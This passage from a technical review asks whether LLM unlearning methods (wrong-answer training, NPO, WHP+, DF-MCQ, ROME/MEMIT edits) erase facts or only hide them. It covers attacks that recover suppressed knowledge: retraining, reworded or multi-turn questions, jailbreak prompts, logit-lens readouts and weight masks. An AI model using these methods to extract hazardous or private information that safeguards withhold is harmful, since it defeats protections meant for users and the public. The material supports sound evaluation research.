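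The paper already gave the 31.2% baseline before the correction, so that figure may come from the data with duplicates. The duplicates probably matter little, because a few repeated names would hardly change the score of a model that knows none of the people.

### Why fine-tuned facts might be easier to remove

Deeb and Roger suggest that knowledge added by fine-tuning may be superficial and therefore easy to undo. They cite *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, which found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. The analogy is imperfect because a wrapper changes how a model uses a capability it already has, whereas Aidan Li's birth year was not in the model before fine-tuning.

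Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge more directly in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* They tested two models that process images and text, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, on real faces and landmarks known from pretraining and on invented ones learned by fine-tuning. Under NPO with identical settings, both models' performance on the fine-tuned knowledge dropped sharply within the first epoch, while performance on the pretrained knowledge declined much more slowly. RIA shows a similar contrast, since it suppressed pretrained facts only weakly. But Chew and colleagues measured performance during unlearning and did not retrain the models afterwards, so their experiment shows that fine-tuned knowledge is easier to suppress, not whether it has been removed.

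They also give a theoretical argument. Let $\gamma$ be the amount by which the score on the unwanted knowledge has to fall. If the model learned that knowledge by fine-tuning, going back to the earlier weights removes it at no cost to what the model knew before. For pretrained knowledge, they prove under certain assumptions that the score on other knowledge must fall by at least

$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K} > 0$$

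The form of the bound suggests that the argument depends heavily on the assumption that moving the weights harms other knowledge. $K$ limits how much the score on the unwanted knowledge can change for a given movement of the weights, so the weights have to move by at least $\gamma/K$. The constant $\mu$ describes how steeply other knowledge declines as they move, and $\varepsilon_0$ allows for a small slope at the starting point.

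Reversing the fine-tuning would work especially well for Random Birthdays. The retain set contained no birthdays, so the reversal would remove all the target facts without losing anything the model was supposed to keep. In TOFU, it would also erase what the model had learned about the fictional authors in the retain set. This argument shows only that such a solution exists, not that RIA finds it.

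*Editing as Unlearning* (2025) compared four unlearning methods with five model-editing methods. The basic unlearning methods did better on fine-tuned knowledge, while the editing methods did better on pretrained knowledge.

Wrong-answer training has also failed when the material came from a model's main training. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tested random relabelling on image classifiers. They gave each image a new random label at every step, which makes their method closer to the flat target than to RIA. They used it to unlearn 500 unusual images of aeroplanes. A classifier trained without those images recognised slightly under half of them, and relabelling brought accuracy down to roughly that level. Fine-tuning on only the retained images then raised the relabelled classifier's accuracy on the 500 images to nearly 100%, while the classifier that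 had never seen them stayed at about 50%. The relabelling had hidden what the classifier learned from those images without removing it.

Siddiqui and colleagues found that random relabelling moved the weights only a short distance, and that methods that moved them further generally resisted recovery better. This could help explain the birthday results. If a short fine-tuning run moves the weights only slightly, a small movement back may be enough to undo it. Measuring how far RIA moves the weights on each dataset would test this and take little compute.

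### Whether invention or fine-tuning makes the difference

The stage of training at which the model learned them is not the only difference between the birthdays and the historical dates. The birthdays are random, each belongs to a person who appears nowhere else, and the model saw them in only a few short sentences. Their randomness alone probably doesn't explain the result, because retraining did recover the exact years of unrelated historical events, which are also hard to infer from one another.

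Facts that a model has seen more often seem to be harder to unlearn. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on fake biographies and found this effect for the biographies that appeared more frequently. The trend was similar for facts from the pretraining data of OLMo-7B, a larger model. Events famous enough for a quiz presumably appear on many web pages, so frequency might explain part of the gap between the Years facts and the birthdays.

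According to *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025), a fine-tuned fact is harder to unlearn when the model learned it from a passage that also contained facts to be retained. A sentence that contains only Aidan Li's name and birth year has no other facts to retain, so it is close to the easiest case for unlearning.

Other fine-tuned facts have come back after retraining. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on TOFU's 200 authors and made it unlearn ten of them. They then tested whether it could give an author's full name from details such as the place and date of birth. Fine-tuning on questions of the same form about other authors brought the forgotten names back, although none of those names appeared in the new training data. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the names came back within a few updates, but fine-tuning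 on different questions about the ten forgotten authors recovered nothing, even though those questions contained the names.

Yoon and colleagues conclude that similarity of form matters more for recovery than similarity of topic. If so, Random Birthdays should have been easy to recover, because its questions all have the same form. The results may differ because TOFU has 20 linked questions and answers about each author, which could teach the model a name more firmly than a few sentences teach it a birthday. Yoon and colleagues did not test RIA, so the difference could also come from the unlearning methods. Either way, unlearning may not remove a fact even if the model learned it by fine-tuning.

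A better experiment would use the same invented facts in pretraining and fine-tuning. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) released pairs of models that make this possible, with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. Both models in a pair were pretrained on the same web text, but the training data for one also included material such as biographies of invented people, with birthdays, repeated up to 256 times. A researcher could fine-tune the unmodified model on the same birthdays, apply RIA to both models and retrain them. If both models gave the birthdays about equally accurately before RIA, but retraining restored only those learned in pretraining, the difference would probably be due to the stage of training. The unmodified model without fine-tuning would provide a baseline for how well a model can score with no knowledge to recover.

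### Hiding birthdays in half of the layers

The retraining test might have failed to recover the birthdays after RIA because it can't recover facts hidden separately for each person. To check this, Deeb and Roger built a model that certainly still contained the birthdays. They froze the second half of its layers and fine-tuned the first half until the model answered 98% of the questions correctly. Then they froze the first half and applied gradient difference to the second. Unlearning could not change the weights trained on the birthdays, so it could only stop the later layers from using the birthdays.

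This time the retain set contained other invented birthdays, so the model could not succeed by suppressing all birth years. Finding settings that worked took an extensive search, and even the final settings took several attempts. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays was 35% after unlearning and rose to 83% after retraining. An earlier version of the paper gives 32% and 92%, with 72% on the retained birthdays, so unlearning also hid some of the birthdays it was meant to keep.

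The test can therefore recover fine-tuned facts even when the model hides them selectively, which makes the low recovery rate in the main experiment more convincing. It still missed some. If the model started at 98%, retraining restored 48 of the 63 points it had lost, about three quarters, even though everything the first half had learned was still there.

Gradient difference also left birthdays recoverable in the stress test but not in the main experiment. Two differences between the experiments could explain this. The more obvious one is that in the main experiment the method could change the weights that held the birthdays. The retain sets also differed, and having to preserve similar birthdays might have pushed the method to hide the birthdays rather than remove them. Running the stress test's retain set with no layers frozen would separate the two explanations. No one has stress-tested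 RIA, and Deeb and Roger say it's unclear how well the result carries over to more natural kinds of hiding. The later layers also learned to hide all the birthdays in a single training run, so they may have used a common mechanism that retraining could undo.

### Benchmarks that use invented facts

Many unlearning evaluations rely on fine-tuned facts. *PULSE* (2025) points out that TOFU and two other well-known benchmarks, MUSE and MLLMU-Bench, test only such facts. Six of the eight earlier benchmarks for image-and-text models that Chew and colleagues list also use fine-tuned knowledge. If fine-tuned facts are easier to remove, results on these benchmarks will overstate how well a method removes what a model learned in pretraining, which includes most of the hazardous knowledge that motivates this research. Good results are more relevant to a company that has fine-tuned a model on customer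 records and later has to delete some. However, that company could also repeat the fine-tuning from its saved weights without those records.

Invented facts do make a control easy to obtain, since a model that was not fine-tuned on them has never learned them. Researchers continue to use them, sometimes with a less informative attack. *BLADE* (2026), which introduces a new unlearning method, tests it on TOFU by fine-tuning the unlearned model on the forget set itself. The method does worse under this attack, but the decline is as hard to interpret as a short relearning time.

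## Asking for the same fact in other formats

If wrong answers have only displaced a fact, the model should give the correct answer, without any retraining, when a question rules the wrong ones out. Sun and colleagues tested for this after training a model on false information about real people. Their experiment is the closest available test of whether RIA displaces facts, although they did not use RIA itself.

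### Obfuscation and uncertainty

Sun and colleagues use the word "obfuscation" for methods that suppress a fact by adding incorrect or irrelevant information. They judge unlearning by how uncertain the model becomes. Let $X$ be a person, such as the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, $R$ a relation, such as "was born in", and $Y$ the possible answers. If $D$ is the training data and $F$ is the fact to forget, the unlearned model should satisfy

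$$H_\theta(Y \mid X, R;\, D) \approx H_\theta(Y \mid X, R;\, D \setminus F)$$

where $H$ is entropy, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. The unlearned model should be about as uncertain as one trained without the fact. Sun and colleagues expect obfuscation to fall short of this, because it moves probability from the true answer to a limited number of distractors. RIA fits the description well. It concentrates the probability on three wrong years, while a model that had never read about Juan Carlos would presumably spread it over many more.

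Entropy depends only on how evenly the probability is spread, not on which answers receive it. At RIA's optimum on a four-option question, the entropy is 1.10 nats out of a maximum of 1.39, yet the correct option is always the least likely. A fairly high entropy is therefore weak evidence that a fact is gone.

### Swapping names with WHP+

Sun and colleagues tested WHP+, a refinement of Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter method. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. To make a model forget Wattenbach, the researchers replace his name in a text with that of an obscure or invented person, such as Paul Marston. They record the original model's probabilities for each next token, change any mention of Marston in the predictions back to Wattenbach, and train the model to give those probabilities when it reads the text with Wattenbach's name.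 After "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in", the model learns to predict what it would have predicted for Marston. Sun and colleagues instead took passages the model had written about unrelated people and put the target's name into them.

Both WHP+ and RIA teach false answers in ordinary prose. Unlike RIA, WHP+ needs no answer key. Its target gives the true answer the probability it would have if the question were about a stranger, rather than zero, so a fully trained WHP+ model would not reveal the answer by ranking it last. WHP+ also replaces a person's whole biography, while each RIA statement concerns one fact.

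Sun and colleagues applied WHP+ to Llama 3.1 8B and five pairs of people from Liu and colleagues' benchmark. The people are little known but real, so the model learned about them in pretraining. For each pair, Sun and colleagues asked open-ended questions, yes-or-no questions and questions with five options. The table also includes their own method, DF-MCQ.

| | Original model | WHP+ | DF-MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
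| Open-ended: overlap with the true answer | 53.0 | 21.0 | 10.7 |
| Open-ended: refusals | 0% | 9.2% | 92.7% |
| Five options: accuracy (chance is 20%) | 74.3% | 36.7% | 18.9% |
| Five options: entropy (maximum 1.61) | 0.18 | 1.10 | 1.61 |
| "Yes" to true statements | 100% | 100% | 77.6% |
| "Yes" to false statements from the WHP+ passages | 30.4% | 100% | 58.1% |
| "Yes" to other false statements | 47.7% | 100% | 65.5% |

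The overlap score measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the model's answer. WHP+ suppressed the facts well by this measure. For example, the model answered "New York City" when asked where the Italian writer Benedetto Varchi was born. But when the questions were multiple choice, the model still chose the right answer almost twice as often as it would have by guessing at random.

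The results for the five pairs vary widely around the average of 36.7%. Two ended at about chance, at 18% and 21%, including one on which the original model had answered every question correctly. Another ended at 72%, well above the original model's 49%, and leftover knowledge alone can't explain so large a rise. Without this pair, the average falls to 28%, so the evidence that the facts survived is weaker than it appears from the overall average.

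Each question also still included one false answer from the training passages, alongside the true answer and three false answers that the passages did not contain. The taught false answer received an average probability of 0.39 and 0.46 in the two pairs at chance, compared with 0.11 in the pair at 72%. Displacement would produce this pattern, but some of it is automatic because the probabilities of the five options add up to one. A cleaner test would ask each question with and without the taught false answer, and check whether the true answer gains more than its proportional share when the taught one is absent.

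### Yes to everything

On the yes-or-no questions, the WHP+ model confirmed every true statement, but it also confirmed every false one, including false statements that did not appear in its training. Its 100% score on the true statements therefore doesn't show whether it still knew the facts.

Sun and colleagues found that this tendency grew with the number of training passages and with the learning rate. Across their settings, the share of "yes" answers correlated at 0.84 with how well the method suppressed open-ended answers. The training passages make many assertions about Wattenbach, and the model apparently learned to treat any statement about Wattenbach as true. RIA also trains on assertions that contradict one another, so it could create the same tendency, though the effect might be weaker with only three false statements per question.

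A tendency to say yes affects true and false statements alike, so comparing the probability of "yes" between them would largely cancel it out. The published entropies allow a rough comparison. If the probability was similar across questions, WHP+ gave "yes" a probability of about 0.85 for true statements and between 0.81 and 0.83 for false ones. With only 23 true statements, a gap this small could easily be due to chance.

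### DF-MCQ and the flat target

DF-MCQ (distribution flattening with multiple-choice questions) trains towards the flat target. For each person, Sun and colleagues had the model write 20 passages and turned them into 300 to 400 questions. The unlearning loss for a question with $C$ options is the divergence between the model's distribution over the answer letters, $P_\theta$, and a flat one:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_\theta \,\|\, \text{flat}) = \log C - H(P_\theta)$$

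Minimising this loss is the same as maximising the entropy. A retain term keeps the model's answers to questions about 100 celebrities close to the original ones.

The training therefore rewarded the maximum entropy seen in the table, and it used the same question format. The results in other formats are more informative. DF-MCQ training included no open-ended questions, yet the model refused 92.7% of the open-ended questions in the test, usually by saying that it could find no information about the person. Another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, refused 88.2%.

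Sun and colleagues regard refusals as a sign of unlearning, because a well-behaved model refuses when it lacks the information to answer. However, they adjusted the learning rate until the model refused to write about the person, so the high refusal rate partly results from this tuning.

To get past the refusals, they told the model that it must answer yes or no. It then said yes to 77.6% of the true statements, but also to 58% and 66% of the two sets of false statements. It said yes to between 69% and 75% of further false statements built from DF-MCQ's own training questions, so most of the 77.6% is probably due to a preference for "yes" rather than remaining knowledge. Instructions can clearly affect the answers, and *Unlearners Can Lie* varies them across six prompt formats that include a reminder to choose "I don't know" when unsure.

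DF-MCQ's results are consistent across three formats, so the model probably learned more than a way of responding to answer letters. But it may still have the facts and hide them in every format by refusing or by spreading its answers evenly across the options. Sun and colleagues did not run a retraining test, which could have revealed whether this was happening.

Sun and colleagues see no clear boundary between obfuscation and unlearning. They argue that with enough different false answers, a model would find it easier to drop the true association than to memorise all the alternatives. Liu and colleagues' results fit the first half of this argument. When they averaged the predictions for 20 replacement names rather than using one, the model's answers became flatter, and it answered more than 90% of questions by saying the information was unavailable. RIA uses far fewer alternatives, with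 only three false answers per question. But neither result shows that a flatter output comes from a missing association rather than a suppressed one.

### Scoring the letter or the text

Even with the same question and the same options, the method of scoring can change the verdict. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* compares two rules. One is the usual choice of the most probable letter. The other shows the model only the question and takes the option whose text has the highest average log-probability per token:

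$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \frac{1}{|a|} \log p(a \mid \text{question})$$

On WMDP's biology questions, fine-tuning restored accuracy by letter more fully than accuracy by text, especially after unlearning with NPO. A test with an optimised prompt instead of fine-tuning showed a similar gap. Accuracy was 53.9% by letter and 26.3% when the model had to write the answer.

The letter score may exaggerate recovery, because fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions also teaches a model how to do well on such questions. The same paper fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictional authors. Its accuracy on questions about other authors rose considerably, although it had never been trained on facts about them. Alternatively, the model may be able to recognise an answer that it can no longer produce, in which case the text score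 understates what is left. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to give the same fine-tuning to a model that never learned the facts and score it by both rules.

The formats also don't always disagree in the same direction. Another test in the paper measured how short an added piece of text could be while still making the model give the right answer. By this measure, NPO slightly reduced what the model retained when it only had to rank the right letter above the other three. The reduction was large when the right letter had to be the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. When the model had to write out the answer, NPO appeared to have increased its knowledge.

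Suppression can also look much weaker on multiple-choice questions than in free text. *POPS* (2026) found this after applying gradient ascent to a model that processes images and text. Multiple-choice accuracy fell from 43.5% to 40.2%, a relative drop of 7.6%, while accuracy on fill-in questions fell from 25.7% to 14.5%, a relative drop of 43.6%. Guessing explains part of the difference, because random guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions. Multiple-choice accuracy above that level fell by 18%, still less than half the drop on fill-in questions.

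Deeb and Roger retrained and scored their models by letter, so both effects could apply to RIA. If they had used prose instead, RIA's weak suppression might have looked stronger, and the recovery after retraining might have looked less complete. But scoring by text would also compare 1975 with the three incorrect years that RIA had made more probable, so a low score might mean only that those years had become more probable than 1975. Replacing them with incorrect years that RIA never taught would show whether the model still gave 1975 a higher probability than the alternatives.

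### Asking again after a wrong answer

Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, removed a distractor more simply. They asked models WMDP's biology questions, told them when an answer was wrong, and had them choose again from the remaining three options. Guessing would then be right 33% of the time. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO were right 51% to 68% of the time, and models unlearned with RMU 35% to 37%. On the cybersecurity questions, models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO were right 40% to 53% of the time.

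Asking a model to reconsider, without saying whether its answer was right, also raised its accuracy. For the versions of Llama 3 8B unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, accuracy rose from about 25% to between 41% and 53%. The request contains no information about the answer, so the knowledge must have come from the model.

However, unlearning had also hurt these models outside biology. The gradient ascent and NPO models scored between 23% and 30% on MMLU, compared with 55% to 57% before unlearning. Several of the models based on Zephyr scored exactly 24.67% on the biology questions under different conditions, as they would if they always chose the same letter. Excluding that letter would force them to rely on whatever knowledge remained. The recovery is real, but it probably has more to do with the models defaulting to one letter than with false facts outweighing true ones.

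Conversation before the test question had a smaller effect. Five practice questions with feedback raised accuracy by about 10 points at most. For the Llama model unlearned with plain NPO, multiple-choice questions about sociology raised accuracy from 25.3% to 31.8%, and questions about biology raised it to 31.3%, which again suggests that the format caused the improvement. Stronger unlearning reduced all these forms of recovery, but the models also stopped changing their answers when told that they were wrong. Pan and Wang interpret this as rigidity rather than deeper forgetting.

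Pan and Wang's test would be misleading for a fully trained RIA model. Gradient ascent tends to shift probability to a single wrong option, so excluding that option can be enough to reveal the right answer. RIA raises the probability of all three wrong options. If its first choice were excluded, the model would choose another wrong option and score 0%, which would count as especially thorough suppression on their measure.

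*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) is more favourable to unlearning, classifying RMU and NPO as erasing knowledge because prompts, passwords and triggers do not bring the capability back. Pan and Wang's results suggest that, at least for NPO, whether it comes back can depend on which prompts an evaluator tries. The classification also does not consider retraining, and the paper acknowledges that light fine-tuning can restore some of the knowledge. Facts it counts as erased can therefore be hidden in the sense used here.

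### Different questions about the same claim

Rewording the questions can show whether a method suppressed a fact or only the answers to the questions it trained on. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) wrote up to eight questions about each of several hundred claims from scientific papers, split the questions into two sets, and applied unlearning to only one set. With gradient difference on the computer science claims, the share of exactly correct answers from OLMo 3 7B fell from 94.2% to 58.2% on the trained questions. On the other questions about the same claims, it fell only from 89.2% to 88.2%.

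The true-or-false questions exaggerate this contrast. The unlearned model got 68 of 101 wrong in the trained set and none of 101 in the other. In the published examples, the statement in the trained set is true and its counterpart in the other set is false. A model that had learned to answer "false" would produce the same pattern, the reverse of WHP+'s tendency to answer yes. The other formats show a smaller gap in the same direction. On fill-in questions, the error rate was 38.6% in the trained set and 17.3% in the other.

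The effect was sometimes broader. On 50 open-ended questions, unlearning lowered the typical probability of each token in the right answer from about 0.25 to 0.075. For Llama 3 8B, NPO with a retain term lowered accuracy on the trained set of questions about medical claims from 71.9% to 26.7%, and on the other set from 56.5% to 15.4%. But the model's MMLU score also fell from 64.8% to 47.3%, so at least part of the drop in accuracy on medical claims was due to general damage.

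Suppression can be limited to the opening of an answer. Yoon and colleagues gave unlearned models the beginning of the sentence that would normally contain a forgotten author's name. The models supplied the right name, with a leakage score of about 0.9, even though they rarely produced the full sentence on their own. Supplying the opening words should not work on RIA, because its false statements keep those words.

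Indirect questions avoid the original wording. For example, a question might ask which continent a person's country of citizenship is in, rather than asking for the country. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such questions and reports the relative fall in accuracy. After NPO, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell by 72% on direct questions, but by only 27% on questions that required reasoning backwards from a false consequence. PALU, a method that raises entropy somewhat as DF-MCQ does, cut the accuracy of Qwen3 14B by 80% on direct questions and left it unchanged on the backward ones. Other combinations of model and method showed the opposite pattern. RMU lowered Llama's accuracy by 22% on direct questions and by 88% on questions that combined two conditions, perhaps because it had damaged the model's ability to handle such questions.

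Some indirect questions would be useless for testing RIA because the true answer and the wrong option it trains lead to the same response. A model that had fully accepted 1978 as the year Juan Carlos became king would still say, correctly, that he took the throne before Pac-Man came out in 1980. Asking how many years separated the two events would be a better test, since the answer is five if the model uses the true year, 1975, and two if it uses 1978.

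## Looking for the suppressed answer inside the model

Anyone with a model's weights can look for the true answer partway through its computation. If the middle layers favour 1975 for Juan Carlos's accession but the output is 1978, the model has kept the fact and something in the later layers overrides it. Researchers have found this pattern in models edited to give one false answer, but nobody seems to have published the same test on an RIA model.

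### The logit lens

For each token it reads, a language model keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, and every layer adds something to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix to get the logits for the next token. Hidden states have the same length throughout the model, so a researcher can apply that matrix after any layer:

$$D^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}(W_U\,h_\ell)$$

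Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and softmax converts logits into probabilities. This technique, called the logit lens, in effect assumes that the remaining layers add nothing, as *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) explains.

Suppose the lens shows 1975 near the top at layer 20 after "Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in". The prompt doesn't contain the year, so it must have come from the weights. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the model still has the fact, because a model can also guess well. A model trained on no text about the Autonomous University of Madrid could still infer from the name that it is in Spain. The best comparison is with a model that never learned the fact.

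Failing to find the answer is weaker evidence than finding it, because training doesn't prepare the middle layers to be read this way. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) warns that the results can be poorly calibrated, especially in early layers. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026), which audits unlearned models, notes that the middle and final layers may represent information differently. It instead uses a "Jacobian lens", which first translates the hidden state into the form used by a later layer. Another option is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the hidden state. *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that a successful probe shows the information is available, but not that the model uses it.

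*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* cites earlier work in which prompts contained misleading examples, and accuracy on the correct answers peaked in the middle layers and then declined. Later layers can therefore override a correct answer without any change to the weights. A fact displaced by training on incorrect answers might show much the same pattern.

### Error injection in GPT-J

*Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?* (Patil, Hase and Bansal, 2024; first released in 2023) compared teaching a false answer with suppressing the true one. The experiments used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and two sets of short factual prompts, CounterFact and zsRE. They included only facts that the model knew and that had one-token answers, which left 587 from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE.

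They edited one fact at a time, mainly with two methods that change MLP weights directly. ROME makes a simple change to one weight matrix, in this case in layer 6, and MEMIT spreads its change over layers 5 to 7. Both methods can be used with different objectives. Error injection raises the probability of one false answer, as RIA's forget term would with a single wrong option. "Fact erasure" minimises the probability of the true answer, much as gradient ascent does.

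Patil and colleagues then used the logit lens to collect the four most probable tokens from each of layers 17 to 21. They counted a fact as recovered if the true answer was among these 20 candidates, since an attacker might be able to check several guesses, as with a password. They also sampled five answers to each of four rewordings of the prompt, to try to recover the fact without looking inside the model. The table shows how often each approach succeeded. Its maximum-entropy columns show results for a defence that flattens the layers' predictions.

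| | Layers: error injection | Layers: fact erasure | Layers: maximum entropy | Rewording: error injection | Rewording: fact erasure | Rewording: maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, ROME | 99.2% | 22.2% | 1.7% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 27.9% |
| CounterFact, MEMIT | 98.6% | 39.2% | 34.2% | 36.4% | 34.1% | 50.8% |
| zsRE, ROME | 20.7% | 41.4% | 2.9% | 10.4% | 15.6% | 18.5% |
| zsRE, MEMIT | 89.7% | 42.5% | 39.9% | 32.6% | 22.2% | 29.7% |

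On CounterFact, error injection left the true answer readable in the model's layers almost every time. Two other edits in the paper provide a rough baseline because they failed, leaving the true answer's probability almost unchanged. After those edits, the true answer was readable about 99% of the time. Error injection with ROME made the false answer nearly certain, yet the true answer was readable just as often. The gap between the two objectives also appeared in GPT-2 XL (99.7% against 35.6% with ROME) and Llama 2 7B (64.9% against 15.9%), although the error-injection edits to Llama were less successful.

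With ROME on zsRE, the order reversed. The gap is too large to be chance, but it depends on how one reads the layers. When Patil and colleagues instead picked the tokens whose probability rose most from one layer to the next, they recovered 45.1% of the answers after error injection and 43.8% after fact erasure. With MEMIT, error injection again left far more answers readable. The paper doesn't explain why the two datasets differ.

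The paper also doesn't explain why the choice of replacement matters so much. With ROME on CounterFact, teaching the model a false answer left 99.2% of the true answers readable, while teaching it to answer with the meaningless word "dummy" left 36.8%. Both objectives raise the probability of a replacement without directly training against the true answer, so this shared feature alone can't explain the 99.2%.

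The ranking is very different under the rewording attack. With ROME, error injection leaked the fewest true answers of the six objectives on both datasets. An evaluator who only asked questions would therefore have chosen error injection, even though on CounterFact it left the true answer easiest to recover from the model's layers. Error injection may do well here partly because, if the model assigns almost all its probability to one false answer, most of the attack's 20 samples will repeat that answer, leaving fewer chances for the true one to appear.

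### The maximum-entropy defence

Patil and colleagues designed the maximum-entropy defence to protect the intermediate layers as well as the output. It maximises the average entropy of the logit-lens predictions over a set of layers $L$:

$$\max \; \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L} H\left(D^{(\ell)}\right)$$

Like DF-MCQ, this objective aims for flat probabilities, but over the whole vocabulary rather than four or five options, and at intermediate layers as well as the output. For GPT-J, $L$ consisted of layers 8, 9 and 16 to 28.

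With ROME, this lowered recovery from the layers to 1.7% on CounterFact and 2.9% on zsRE. But those layers include all five that the attack reads, so the edit was optimised directly against the test. Rewording the prompt still recovered 27.9% of the CounterFact answers. For those facts at least, failing to find the answer with the original prompt did not mean that the model had lost it.

The defence worked less well with MEMIT, where the layers still revealed 34.2% and 39.9% of the answers. Patil and colleagues suggest that spreading an edit over several layers may make a model more vulnerable. They also note that the MEMIT edits did less damage to other knowledge, so the edits may have been weaker.

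Adding reworded prompts to the edit worked as a defence only when the attacker used exactly the same rewordings. More aggressive edits reduced the leakage, but they also lowered accuracy by 27.8 points on related prompts with the same answer.

### How error injection differs from RIA

Error injection teaches one false answer, while RIA teaches three that contradict one another. Error injection also edits one fact at a time, while Deeb and Roger unlearned 785 together. ROME and MEMIT change only a few weight matrices, so whatever the other layers store about the fact survives, whereas RIA can change those layers too. This restriction can't fully explain the CounterFact result, though, because fact erasure had the same restriction and left far fewer answers readable.

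Patil and colleagues also tried ordinary gradient-based fine-tuning, limited to one weight matrix and with a cap on how far each weight could move. This is somewhat closer to RIA. On GPT-2 XL, the true answer was among the most probable tokens in the layers in 98.7% of cases after error injection and 93.4% after fact erasure. It was among the tokens whose probability rose most between layers in 24.3% and 96.1% of cases, respectively. Which objective appears to hide more can therefore depend on how the answer is extracted, so a test of RIA should use several extraction methods.

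### One mask that reverses many false answers

Reading an answer from a middle layer doesn't show that the model could still use it. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested this by trying to undo false-answer edits without supplying the true answers. They used ROME and MEMIT to teach false facts, such as that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. They then trained a mask, a pattern of zeros and ones that switches off some of the weights in the edited matrix:

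$$\hat{W}_{\text{masked}} = \hat{W} \odot K$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies each weight in $\hat{W}$ by the matching entry of $K$. They trained one mask on 3,000 edits to make the original answer more probable than the false one, while switching off few weights and keeping the model's behaviour close to the original. They then applied it to edits of 1,700 other facts.

Before masking, the edited models preferred the original answer in at most 7.2% of cases. With the mask, they preferred it in 68% to 82% of the unseen cases, across both methods and three models. In 60% to 78%, their top prediction also matched the original model's. The mask switched off 4.5% to 15.3% of the weights in the edited layer. Because it only removes weights and wasn't trained on these facts, it is unlikely to have taught the model the answers.

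Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits suppress the old fact rather than overwrite it. The edited layer produces an unusually strong signal, and later layers attend to it too much. Applying the mask during editing cut the success rate from 98% to 38%, so the edits seem to depend heavily on this mechanism. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) also traced the return of original answers under carefully chosen prompts partly to later attention layers.

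This is strong evidence that a wrong answer can displace the original, though again only for narrow edits. GPT-2 XL gave the original answers an average probability of 0.045, and after ROME's edits it gave the false ones 0.87. RIA's target for each wrong option is only 1/3, so it might not need such a strong signal. Training a mask to reverse RIA's weight changes on some facts and testing it on others would show whether RIA also relies on a shared mechanism.

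### Traces of a concept in the weights

The logit lens also works on weights. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of vectors, $o = \sum_j m_j v_j$, where the prompt determines each activation $m_j$ and the vectors $v_j$ are part of the model's weights. Multiplying a vector by the model's output matrix shows which tokens it promotes. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, found a vector in Llama 2 7B that promotes "Harry", "Hog", "Row" and "wand". They collected 285 such "concept vectors" from two models, keeping a vector only if adding noise to it disrupted answers about its own concept much more than answers about other concepts.

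They did not test RIA. The closest method they tested was direct preference optimisation (DPO), with text the model had written about a different concept as the preferred answer. For example, the model might learn to respond to a prompt about Harry Potter with text about Netflix. Unlike RIA, DPO also trains against the original answer. They also used MEMIT to replace true answers with "dummy".

After DPO, the Llama concept vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.999 with the originals, compared with 0.924 after the "dummy" edits and 0.179 when Hong and colleagues damaged the vectors on purpose. They conclude that fine-tuning methods suppress knowledge without erasing it. But DPO changed the model's answers about other concepts nearly as much as its answers about the target. On a scale where 1 means identical to the original answer, answers about other concepts scored 0.26 and answers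 about the target scored 0.18. With so little selective forgetting, the small change in the concept vectors is not surprising.

They also measured how strongly prompts activated the vectors. For ten concepts, unlearning with DPO lowered the average activation from 2.50 to 1.42, and two jailbreak prompts raised it to 2.03 and 2.16. This fits the idea that the knowledge is still there but the model uses it less. However, the same jailbreaks raised the activation even more in the original model, so the increase isn't specific to unlearned models.

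Concept vectors are also too broad to show whether the model still stores a single date. A vector that promotes words about Spanish royalty could remain unchanged even if the model had lost the year 1975. The year might be stored in other vectors, in attention layers or in the weights that determine when each vector becomes active.

### Small networks with readable weights

In very small networks, researchers can read the stored knowledge directly. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks on logical formulas made up of several clauses. A clause might require inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 all to be true. The network should answer yes if any clause is satisfied. Each clause leaves a recognisable pattern in the first layer's weights, so a clause can stand in for a fact.

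They made the networks stop recognising one clause, using gradient ascent and two other methods, but did not include training on wrong answers as a separate method. With only two possible answers, however, gradient ascent and training on wrong answers push the output in the same direction, though not equally strongly, because making "yes" less likely makes "no" more likely. The gradient ascent results are therefore more relevant to RIA here than they would be with four options.

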